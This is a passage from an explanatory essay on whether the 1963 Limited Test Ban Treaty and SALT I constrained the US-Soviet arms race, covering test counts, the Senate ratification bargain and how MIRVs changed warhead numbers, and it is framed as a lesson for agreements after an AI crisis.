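# Did nuclear agreements reached after crises constrain the arms race, and would agreements after an AI crisis do better?

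## The missile crisis, the 1963 test ban and the 1972 missile limits

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was the first major arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. SALT I, a pair of agreements signed in May 1972, was the first to limit the long-range missiles they aimed at each other. The treaty came less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, and commentators often count SALT I as a later part of the same response. Neither ended the arms race, and both countries kept testing nuclear weapons underground and adding warheads to their missiles. Historians still dispute how much the agreements constrained the arms race. The answer bears on whether an accident or attack involving artificial intelligence (AI) would lead the United States and China to limit their main competition or only minor parts of it.

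### Fallout, the moratorium and its end

Nuclear testing became a political issue because of fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion in the open air scatters over long distances. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The State Department's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* puts the force of the explosion at about 15 million tons of TNT, almost double the prediction. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the people of a nearby atoll. By 1959, according to the JFK Library, radioactive deposits had turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States.

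Diplomats began to discuss an end to testing in a United Nations disarmament subcommittee in May 1955, without result. The Soviet government increased the pressure for a halt at the end of March 1958 by announcing that it had stopped testing on its own. President Dwight Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating, so scientists from eight countries met in Geneva that summer. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, the scientists concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. The United States, the Soviet Union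 and Britain, then the only nuclear powers, opened negotiations on 31 October and soon stopped testing.

This moratorium rested on parallel announcements, not a treaty. Eisenhower formally ended it at the close of 1959, though none of the three powers resumed testing. By the spring of 1960 negotiators were close to a ban on everything except small underground tests. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The leaders had planned to settle the remaining points at a summit in Paris, but the summit collapsed and the agreement was lost.

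On 30 August 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would test again. Its new series included a bomb of 57 megatons (57 million tons of TNT), the largest in history. President John Kennedy answered with underground tests in September and atmospheric tests the following April. The two countries together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

In the late summer of 1962 the American and British governments offered the Soviet Union a choice of two treaties, one banning all nuclear tests, including those underground, and the other banning only tests in the air, space and the sea. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, Soviet negotiators refused the comprehensive ban because it required inspections and the limited one because it let testing continue. The outline of the 1963 treaty had therefore been proposed before the Cuban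 crisis began.

### Nine months from Cuba to a treaty

In October 1962 the United States learned from spy plane flights that Soviet troops were installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the two countries were close to nuclear war for almost two weeks, until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

The first formal result of the missile crisis was the hotline, a direct link that the US and Soviet governments agreed on 20 June 1963. It connected teleprinters in the Pentagon and the Kremlin and cut the time a message needed from hours to minutes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, its designers chose written messages over telephone calls because leaders would have time to read carefully before responding, while a conversation would have depended on rapid translation. The first message was sent on 30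 August. A hotline is a confidence-building measure, which makes rivals less likely to misread each other but limits no capability. The parliamentary network PNND dates the idea and early drafts to 1954 and credits the Cuban crisis with finally prompting the agreement.

The test ban took longer. The Cuban crisis added to the pressure for an agreement, and the test-ban talks were the obvious focus because they were, according to the National Academies, "the only serious, well-advanced arms control negotiations in progress". The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions on testing immediately after the crisis. But six more months of negotiations over a comprehensive ban failed, mainly because the two sides could not agree on how many on-site inspections of suspicious events each country would accept per year.

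Kennedy broke the deadlock with a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, in which he called for an easing of the Cold War and announced high-level talks in Moscow. Khrushchev praised it as the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, a ban his negotiators had refused a year earlier. Talks opened on 15 July and took ten days. The foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on 10 October.

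The 1963 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris leaves the territory of the country responsible. The treaty has no expiry date and doesn't limit the number or size of underground tests. It doesn't provide for inspectors because each side judged that it could detect the banned tests with its national technical means, which are the satellites, seismometers and other instruments a state uses to check a rival's compliance from outside its territory. France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China, which was about to test its own, refused to sign.

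### Launchers, warheads and missile defence

SALT I dealt with the missiles themselves, and its terms depend on the difference between launchers and warheads. A launcher is an underground silo or a submarine tube that fires one missile, and a warhead is the nuclear weapon the missile carries. When each missile carried one warhead, counting launchers also counted warheads. This stopped being true with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which put several warheads on one missile, each able to hit a different target. The United States was already fitting MIRVs to its missiles during the negotiations.

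Missile defence used radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. Each superpower relied on being able to retaliate after an attack, but a rival with a good enough defence might hope to strike first and then stop the retaliation. The usual argument, given by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), is that the other side responds by building more offensive weapons to overwhelm the defence, and an arms race results. Limits on defence could thus remove a reason to build more missiles.

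Talks opened in November 1969, and on 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two documents in Moscow. The ABM Treaty, named for anti-ballistic missiles, prohibited either country from defending its whole territory. Each could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each (State Department, 1972). Neither could develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The United States, which had planned 12 sites in all, had to abandon one already under construction in Montana. The two countries later halved the permitted total to 100 interceptors each, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

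The Interim Agreement dealt with offensive missiles and was to last five years. It froze launchers at the number in service or under construction, with some room to move from land to sea:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, baseline | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

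The Soviet land-based figure was an American estimate. The Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* gives 1,607 instead, while its fact sheet, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, gives 1,618. The difference of eleven silos does not affect any of the arguments about the agreement. Each submarine launcher above the baseline had to replace an older launcher, on land or at sea, which its owner then dismantled, so the submarine ceilings did not allow either country's total to grow. On the 1972 figures, the United States could have 1,710 launchers in all and the Soviet Union 2,358, however they divided them.

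The 1972 limits left the Soviet Union with over a third more launchers than the United States. But the agreement did not cover bombers, where the United States was ahead, and it put no limit on warheads. It also left out mobile land-based missiles, over American objections. Both sides could modernise what they had, as long as they did not enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 per cent or convert silos for light or older missiles to take modern heavy ones. The State Department told Nixon that the United States could still convert its launchers for Minuteman III and Poseidon, the new missiles that carried MIRVs.

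As with the test ban, each side relied on its own national technical means for verification. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately conceal weapons from them, and a joint commission would take up questions about compliance. Official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes the accord as "essentially a holding action" to buy time for a more complete agreement. Many in Congress disliked the unequal numbers, and when both houses approved the agreement, they asked the President to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

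### How far each agreement came out of a crisis

The Cuban missile crisis explains the timing of the test ban better than its content. American negotiators had already raised a ban limited to tests in the air, in space and underwater in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The change after the crisis was on the Soviet side. The historian Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation could achieve nothing more. Kennedy and Khrushchev could then use a test ban to ease their quarrel over Germany without saying so. Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb, which would be far harder to build if West Germany signed the ban. West Germany would also have less reason to want a bomb if the Soviets left West Berlin alone.

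Fear after the missile crisis cannot fully explain the test ban. Burr and Montford show that Khrushchev refused to consider a limited ban until late spring 1963, more than half a year after the crisis. Both governments also had reasons for a ban that had little to do with Cuba. Kennedy wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, which he thought 15 to 25 countries might hold by the 1970s, and he worried most about China. Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev hoped to isolate the Chinese, with whom the Soviet leadership was quarrelling bitterly. Public anxiety about fallout predated both the crisis and these other concerns.

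Earlier crises had not helped arms control. The U-2 affair wrecked a near-agreement in 1960, and the testing moratorium collapsed during the Berlin confrontation a year later. The Cuban missile crisis may have turned out differently because a draft treaty already existed and both leaders had come close to nuclear war. Largely because of the draft, negotiators needed only ten days to finish the treaty once the political decision came.

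SALT I is much harder to attribute to the missile crisis. In January 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both countries' long-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union declined because the United States had more weapons, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, a guide from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Historians at the Department of Defense write that the Soviet Union, having backed down in Cuba in the face of superior American forces, began a concerted build-up, above all of land-based missiles. By the end of the decade it had reached rough parity, meaning that either country could absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in reply. A freeze became attractive to both countries only at that point, so if the crisis led to SALT I, it did so through a large expansion of the Soviet arsenal.

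The two governments agreed in mid-1968 to negotiate, but another crisis, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August, delayed the talks. On the American side, the Vietnam War did more to produce SALT I than memories of the missile crisis did. Once the talks began, the pressure on Nixon came mostly from home. Cameron traces it to the backlash against the war, which made Congress reluctant to pay for new weapons. In August 1969, funding for Nixon's missile defence survived in the Senate by a single vote. By late 1970 Nixon had little to show in Vietnam or in his approaches to China, and he needed a success. The White House accelerated the arms talks and had a framework by May 1971.

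### Four ways to constrain an arms race

Whether these agreements constrained the arms race depends on how constraint is measured. There are at least four measures, and an agreement can do well on one and badly on another.

Quantity, meaning the number of launchers, warheads and test explosions, is the easiest part of the arms race to check. The Interim Agreement limited only the number of launchers, and the test ban did not limit the number of any weapon.

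Quality includes the weapons' accuracy, their power and the number of warheads each missile carries. Thomas Schelling, a strategist whose ideas shaped the theory of arms control, complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued over numbers and neglected the race in technology. Cameron starts from this complaint, which implies that freezing the number of missiles might achieve little if the missiles keep improving.

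The danger of war is the chance that leaders start a nuclear war, deliberately or by mistake. It depends partly on weapons, because a country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has reason to fire early, and partly on whether leaders can communicate in a crisis. The ABM Treaty and the hotline were both meant to reduce this danger rather than the size of the arsenals. The danger of war is the hardest of the four to measure, because the evidence consists of war plans, leaders' statements and crises that stopped short of war.

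The case for the test ban is strongest on harm to bystanders, meaning injury to people outside the contest, above all from fallout. The ban ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, although France and China continued for years. Burr and Montford cite a study that American health agencies completed in 2001, which tentatively concluded that fallout exposure may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

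All four require a comparison with what would have happened without the agreement. After a treaty, a number may rise more slowly than it otherwise would have, or stay flat for reasons unrelated to the treaty. For example, the Interim Agreement froze the number of American missile launchers in 1972, but according to the State Department's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the United States had added none since 1967.

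## The case that the test ban left weapons development alone

Critics of the Limited Test Ban Treaty say it did not slow the development of new nuclear weapons. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, argue that the treaty did not impede either superpower's weapons work "but merely drove it underground". The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), thinks the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race" because it allowed underground tests. The museum also quotes the State Department, which concedes that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons".

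Burr and Montford go further, arguing that the treaty "facilitated" the development of weapons by making underground tests "a routine event". An angrier essay in The New York Review of Books calls the peace movement's apparent triumph of 1963 "a bonanza for the military and its industrial allies". These critics don't defend atmospheric testing, and several credit the treaty with reducing fallout, but they regret that the three governments settled for less than a comprehensive test ban.

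The test ban left weapons development alone if designers went on producing the weapons their governments wanted. Critics who say the treaty helped weapons development need different evidence, namely tests or weapons that the superpowers would not have had without it.

### Test counts before and after 1963

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists tests by country and year. The two superpowers' totals are:

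| | United States | Soviet Union | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1962 | 300 | 221 | 521 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| 1964–1992 | 683 | 494 | 1,177 |

About two thirds of all American and Soviet tests came after the treaty. But that period lasted 29 years, compared with 18 years of testing before the treaty, so yearly rates are a better guide. Whether the yearly rate rose after the treaty depends on which earlier years it is compared with.

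American and Soviet nuclear tests fell from a combined 175 in 1962 to 54 in 1964, a drop of almost 70 per cent. But 1962 is a poor baseline for judging the treaty's effect, because it was the busiest year of testing in history. It came soon after a moratorium of almost three years, so both countries probably had designs waiting to be tested.

A longer baseline reverses the result, with the United States averaging about 17 tests a year from 1945 to 1962 and about 24 a year from 1964 to 1992. But this comparison overstates the critics' case, because the earlier period includes five years without American tests, three between 1947 and 1950, when the programme was young, and two during the moratorium. Excluding those years raises the earlier average to 23, close to the later one.

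The fairest baseline is probably 1955 to 1958, the last four years of regular testing before the moratorium. The United States and the Soviet Union together averaged about 53 tests a year in that period and about 61 from 1964 to 1970. The American rate rose from 36 to 45, while the Soviet rate stayed at about 16. Even this comparison favours the treaty's defenders, because all the nuclear powers rushed through extra tests in the autumn of 1958, which raised the baseline.

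So the treaty did not reduce testing below its late-1950s level, though it may have prevented a further rise. The combined total had climbed from 24 tests in 1955 to 111 in 1958 and 175 in 1962, and underground tests cost more than tests in the open air. Without the treaty, the two countries might have continued to conduct well over 61 tests a year, but how many more can't be estimated from the counts.

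The treaty probably did slow Soviet testing for a while. The Arms Control Association's figures imply that only two of the 221 Soviet tests before 1963 took place underground, compared with at least 85 American tests. The Soviet Union therefore had to learn how to test underground, which American engineers already knew how to do. It conducted only nine tests in 1964, and its yearly total did not exceed the American total until 1976.

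A count of tests also gives a 57-megaton explosion the same weight as one of less than a kiloton. The quality of weapons depends more on what designers learned from each test than on how many tests they held.

### What designers could learn underground

Some tests show whether a new warhead design explodes with the intended force at the intended size and weight. Designers can run these tests in a shaft in the Nevada desert about as well as in the open air, because a nuclear device releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, before its surroundings can make any difference. Other tests measure what an explosion does to silos, radars, satellites and other warheads. Many of those effects depend on the air or on altitude, so designers cannot fully reproduce them underground.

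The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, set out what the United States would lose in a memorandum of 16 July 1963, the day after the Moscow talks opened. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), addressed to the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, named five areas:

- bombs of 10 to 100 megatons;
- effects that might disable missiles in their silos, including the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can wreck electronics;
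- the reliability of systems for getting warheads past missile defences;
- the design of effective and economical missile defences;
- the effects of tactical weapons, which are nuclear weapons for use on the battlefield.

In 1962 the United States set off a megaton-range explosion, code-named Starfish, 400 kilometres above the Earth. According to the National Academies, it had severe effects that nobody had predicted, including damage to satellites at great distances. An underground test could not have revealed these effects, because they depended on the altitude of the explosion.

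Very large yields were difficult to test underground because the explosions shook the ground. The Nevada test site was close to Las Vegas and the Hoover Dam, and the California congressman Craig Hosmer warned that large explosions there would cause unacceptable damage. Hosmer (1963), in *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital*, called for a second site. The Chiefs had also warned that without a site for underground megaton tests, the United States would struggle to improve weapons of up to 10 megatons.

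This limit turned out to be looser than they feared. According to the essay in The New York Review of Books, the United States went on to test megaton-range weapons underground, and its scientists learned to do "almost everything" there that they had once thought possible only in the atmosphere. Its examples include penetration aids, which are decoys and other devices that help warheads get past a defence. Bombs of tens of megatons still could not be tested underground, and neither superpower has tested one since 1962.

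But the arms race was already turning to smaller warheads. A missile can lift only so much weight, so one with MIRVs needs small, light warheads. Greater accuracy made small warheads sufficient. The distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of its yield, so a warhead that lands half as far from the silo needs about an eighth of the yield. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, based on a declassified history, describes the same reasoning.

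American designers did this work after the treaty took effect. The laboratory at Livermore in California began development engineering on the W62, the warhead for Minuteman III, in June 1964, and quantity production followed in March 1970, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Livermore's W68, for the submarine missile Poseidon, had to be small enough for 14 to fit on one missile and was the smallest strategic warhead the United States ever deployed. Any test explosion during the engineering of either weapon had to be underground.

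Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said in 1971 that without the test programme since 1963, the United States would have had systems "a fraction as effective" against defended targets instead of Poseidon and Minuteman III. His statement is quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Walske had reason to praise the programme, so he may have overstated the difference. But he was still attributing the most important American missiles of the period to testing that the treaty allowed.

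### The price of ratification

In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President Kennedy (1963) called the treaty "the first concrete result of eighteen years of effort" to limit the arms race. Within five weeks he promised senators a vigorous programme of weapons development.

The Joint Chiefs were the main reason. The treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Burr and Montford judge that it would have failed if the Chiefs had testified against it. In April 1963 the Chiefs had argued that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could give the United States superiority in every area of nuclear weapons technology. In a July memorandum they called a limited ban "militarily disadvantageous" and concluded that only overriding non-military reasons could justify it. But they preferred it to the comprehensive ban then under discussion, and noted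 as one of its advantages that continued underground testing could keep the weapons laboratories active and their scientists in place.

By 12 August the Chiefs had found their non-military reasons. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they hoped that the treaty would deepen the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce international tension. They accepted the military risks on condition that the United States adopted four safeguards:

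1. "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, to improve American weapons in all significant areas;
2. modern weapons laboratories, with research programmes that would attract and keep good scientists;
3. the facilities to resume atmospheric testing promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty;
4. better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

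The Chiefs' most serious reservation was their fear of "a euphoria in the West" that would make the United States and its allies less willing to spend money and effort on defence. To guard against this, their first two safeguards committed the government to continue weapons work after the treaty took effect.

Many senators shared the Chiefs' worries. The Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval by 16 votes to 1, but Senator John Stennis led a separate inquiry into the military consequences. His subcommittee approved a critical report by 6 votes to 1, according to the Press (1963), a New Zealand newspaper. In the Senate debate recorded in *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications* (1963), Stennis said that the evidence alarmed him and that he would vote no. He had asked whether the United States needed atmospheric tests to defend itself against missiles, to penetrate Soviet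 defences and to make sure its own missiles survived a surprise attack.

On 9 September the Senate's two party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, suggested that Kennedy put his assurances in writing. Kennedy (1963) replied the next day in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, promising that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward" with all the necessary staff and money. He also promised to keep strong weapons laboratories, improve detection and stay ready to test in the atmosphere. Dirksen announced that he would vote for the treaty and predicted that the letter would calm other senators. The Congressional Research Service considers Kennedy's assurances instrumental in winning Dirksen's support and, with it, the Senate's.

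The treaty's supporters also denied that it would disarm anyone. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate that it was "in no way a disarmament treaty" (*Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1963). He quoted a Soviet reply to Chinese critics, which pointed out that the Soviet Union could still test underground and enlarge its stockpile. Both governments therefore defended the treaty partly by arguing that their weapons programmes could continue.

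The Federation of American Scientists supported the treaty, but its newsletter article *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) reported that the discussion of safeguards became so intense that several witnesses thought the treaty might speed up the arms race. The administration told senators that it would expand underground testing beyond the programme already planned for the 1964 budget year. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the American atomic bomb project, argued in a letter to a newspaper that the treaty would probably harm the cause of peace if the government carried out a vigorous programme of this kind.

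Hosmer feared the opposite, that the government would not keep its promises. He called them a "solemn compact" with the American people and estimated that honouring them would cost about $1 billion for new equipment and facilities, plus $250 million a year to run. McNamara had estimated that staying ready to test in the atmosphere would cost $200 million. Hosmer wanted a large programme, so his figures are better evidence of what the treaty's sceptics expected in return than of what the safeguards cost.

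Kimball and Boese write that Kennedy promised underground testing in exchange for the Chiefs' support. This is accurate, but it does not prove that the treaty accelerated weapons development. The United States had been testing underground since September 1961, well before anyone proposed the safeguards. It held 47 tests in 1963 and 45 in 1964, so the bargain produced no immediate jump. The yearly total later peaked at 56 in 1968, but the Vietnam-era competition in missiles and missile defences could have caused that increase without a treaty. The promise probably mattered most because it made the programme hard to cut, since a president who slowed it would have had to explain why he was abandoning a condition of the Senate's consent.

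### Whether the laboratories lost what they feared

The main reply to the critics is that people who developed weapons fought the treaty, which they would have had little reason to do if it left their work alone. According to the National Academies, laboratory representatives stressed at the Senate hearings how much a restriction to underground tests would limit their technology. Edward Teller, a former director of Livermore, suggested that the Soviet Union had agreed to the treaty only because its tests of 1961 and 1962 had taught it how to defend itself against missiles.

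Of the directors of the two main design laboratories, John Foster of Livermore opposed the treaty, but Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos supported it. The FAS Newsletter also records how McNamara and several senior scientists answered the opponents' technical objections.

McNamara said that the United States could have built very large bombs in the 1950s and had repeatedly decided not to. Smaller weapons destroyed more targets for the same resources and were easier to protect from attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also admitted that they had not considered very large bombs important. The treaty did restrict the development of these bombs, but the American military had little wish to develop them.

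Missile defence was a more serious concern. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, argued that its hardest problems were finding incoming warheads, telling them apart from decoys and handling many at once. These were mostly problems for radars and computers, and engineers could develop the interceptors' nuclear warheads through underground tests. McNamara conceded that the ban would hinder some of the work on getting American warheads past a Soviet defence. Underground tests could show how well a warhead withstood radiation from a defensive explosion, but could not fully show how well it withstood the blast.

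The treaty also left doubts about whether missile silos would survive an attack. McNamara answered that the United States would continue to make up for such doubts with "conservative designs, wide dispersal, and large quantities of missiles". This is an awkward defence of an arms control treaty, because it implies that limiting what designers could learn might give the military a reason to want more missiles. That would be a case of substitution, in which competition moves from an activity that an agreement limits to one that it leaves free. Any effect on the number of American launchers can't have lasted long, because the United States stopped adding them in 1967.

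The laboratories' later work counts against their warnings. Livermore, whose director had testified against the treaty, designed the warheads for Minuteman III and Poseidon. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the Minuteman III warhead, the W62, was vulnerable to X-rays from a defensive nuclear explosion. But designers could test vulnerability to radiation underground, so it is hard to blame the ban for this weakness.

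The government's own decisions also support this view. In January 1976 President Gerald Ford relaxed the third safeguard, requiring only a "basic capability" to resume atmospheric testing. The Congressional Research Service attributes the change partly to cost and the likely unpopularity of such tests, but also to advances in underground testing that had made atmospheric tests less important. In 1993 Congress banned spending on the capability.

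The treaty may have slowed Soviet weapons development more than American. McNamara told the Senate that it would "retard Soviet progress" and so prolong American technological superiority, and the low Soviet test counts of the mid-1960s fit this prediction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected that Soviet designers could catch up in small weapons by testing underground, but only at great expense. Glenn Seaborg, who oversaw the American laboratories as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, counted lower costs among the treaty's benefits. But he ended *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban* with a plea for a comprehensive ban.

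Teller and Foster were therefore right that the treaty would deny designers some knowledge, but they overestimated how much this would hinder the weapons the United States wanted. The critics have a strong case that the treaty left the development of those weapons largely alone, but their claim that it sped the work up is weaker. A comprehensive ban would have been a much greater obstacle. If Walske was even roughly right about the value of the tests after 1963, the United States would have had to deploy less effective versions of Poseidon and Minuteman III, or wait longer for missiles it could trust.

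## The case that SALT I moved the race from missiles to warheads

American designers tested small warheads underground in the 1960s. These warheads went onto missiles whose launchers SALT I froze in 1972. Critics say the freeze achieved little because each country could still put more warheads on every missile. The historian Kieninger (2016) goes further in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, arguing that the agreement "spurred the arms race".

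Warhead counts are enough to show that SALT I failed to stop MIRVs, but to show that it encouraged them, Kieninger needs evidence that the two countries deployed more MIRVs, or deployed them sooner, than they would have without the agreement.

### How one missile attacks several targets

A missile burns its main fuel in the first few minutes of flight. Its warhead then separates and coasts to the target without an engine, so its speed and direction at separation largely decide where it lands. A MIRVed missile has a small extra stage, which engineers call the bus, with its own guidance system and thrusters and all the warheads on board. An attack goes through these steps:

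1. The main rocket carries the bus into space and drops away.
2. The bus steers onto a path that ends at the first target and releases one warhead.
3. The bus fires its thrusters to change its speed or direction slightly, which puts it on a path to the second target, and releases another warhead.
4. It repeats this until no warheads are left, and may release decoys along the way.
5. The warheads re-enter the atmosphere separately and hit their targets at nearly the same time.

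Slight changes of speed are enough to send the warheads to different targets because each warhead still has thousands of kilometres to travel. But the bus carries little fuel, so one missile's targets must all be in the same region.

Some older missiles, including the American Polaris A-3 and one version of the Soviet SS-9, carried three warheads but no bus to aim them separately, so the three fell in a cluster around a single target. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* record that General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a meeting with President Nixon in June 1969 that one Spartan, an American interceptor with a four-megaton warhead, would destroy all three warheads of a Soviet cluster. One interceptor could not do the same to a group of American MIRVs, presumably because they flew too far apart.

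A defender therefore needs at least one interceptor for every MIRV warhead. Ten missiles with ten warheads each would use up the 100 interceptors that the ABM Treaty allowed at a site, even if every interceptor hit. To keep up, the defender would have to add ten interceptors for each missile the attacker added. In a 1967 *Life* magazine interview quoted in Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, McNamara said that MIRVs would "exhaust their defenses".

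### Why MIRVs in silos reward striking first

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the missile inside. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys about 70 and has none left, while the victim still has about 30. An attacker with single-warhead missiles cannot destroy more missiles than it fires, however accurate its missiles are.

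MIRVs remove this protection. The attacker can now aim two warheads at each silo, which leaves a missile only a 9 per cent chance of surviving (0.3 × 0.3), and still keep many of its own missiles in reserve:

| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Attacker's warheads left | Victim's missiles left | Victim's warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one aimed at each silo) | 100 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
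| 3 (two aimed at each silo) | 67 | 99 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 (two aimed at each silo) | 20 | 800 | 9 | 90 |

More generally, a missile with *n* warheads, each with a chance *p* of destroying a different silo, destroys *n* × *p* enemy missiles on average. When *n* × *p* is greater than one, the attacker destroys more missiles than it uses. With three warheads per missile, any chance above a third is enough, and with ten, any chance above a tenth. Both countries can do this sum, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, called the MIRVed missile in a silo a "good killer, but not a good survivor".

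Real arsenals were less tempting to attack than the example suggests, because both countries also had missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not easily find at sea. Accuracy was also a problem. James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973 to 1975, complained that Poseidon's warheads were too weak and inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. The Defense Department's official history, *SALT II*, shows how much American officials disagreed about the Soviet threat to American missiles. Schlesinger's office feared a surprise attack on Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. The Joint Chiefs thought such an attack "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force considered the threat grossly exaggerated.

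Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation at SALT, gave other officials estimates of how many American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* of 19 June 1969, he said that 79 per cent would survive if both countries froze all their strategic weapons and banned MIRVs, compared with 44 per cent without any agreement. In a force of 1,054 missiles, that would be about 830 survivors rather than about 460. A colleague thought the lower figure could fall further, while a member of the White House staff thought missile defences might keep it from falling.

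### What 1,710 missiles could carry

At the end of 1969, the missiles in the 1,710 American launchers that SALT I later froze carried about 1,700 warheads, counting each Polaris cluster as one warhead. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, reports that Minuteman III, with up to three warheads, went on alert in August 1970 and that Poseidon went on patrol in March 1971. Eventually 31 submarines carried 16 Poseidon missiles each. Each missile had room for 14 warheads, but the yearly totals work out at ten per missile.

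By the end of 1978 the same number of missiles carried more than four times as many warheads:

| Missile | Number | Warheads each | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan II | 54 | 1 | 54 |
| Minuteman II | 450 | 1 | 440 |
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Polaris A-3 | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Poseidon | 496 | 10 | 4,960 |
| **Total** | **1,710** | | **7,264** |

Ten of the Minuteman II missiles carried radio transmitters for sending launch orders in a war, so they add nothing to the total. The Interim Agreement would have allowed even more warheads. Three on each of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles and ten on each submarine missile would have come to about 9,600. About three quarters of the actual increase happened after 1971, so a ban on further MIRV deployment in May 1972 could still have prevented most of it.

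The Soviet Union started later and had larger missiles. Kieninger dates its first MIRV deployments to 1974. *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989*, an earlier edition of Norris and Cochran's compilation, first includes them in its year-end count for 1975. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each, 360 SS-19s with six and 150 SS-17s with four, for a total of 5,840 warheads on 818 missiles. Another 580 missiles, counted at one warhead each, brought the land-based total to 6,420 warheads on 1,398 missiles. In 1972 it had 1,547 land-based missiles and the same number of warheads. Over this period it gave up about 150 missiles and gained almost 4,900 warheads.

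### Strategic warheads and total stockpiles

In June 1972 Alexander Haig, deputy to Nixon's national security adviser Henry Kissinger, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to defend the unequal launcher limits. According to Kieninger, Haig explained that the 1,710 American missiles added up to about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union.

These figures are hard to match with other counts for 1972. Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987* reproduces the Pentagon's published estimates for mid-1972, which gave the United States 5,700 warheads and the Soviet Union 2,500, including those on bombers. Norris and Cochran counted about 4,000 warheads on American missiles alone at the end of 1972. That count passed 5,900 only in 1975, and their Soviet total reached 3,700 only in 1977. Haig may have been forecasting for the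 mid-1970s. If the letter was meant to describe 1972, it understated the American lead.

The series that Norris and Cochran compiled for the end of each year separates missiles from the whole strategic force, which also includes bombs and missiles on long-range aircraft:

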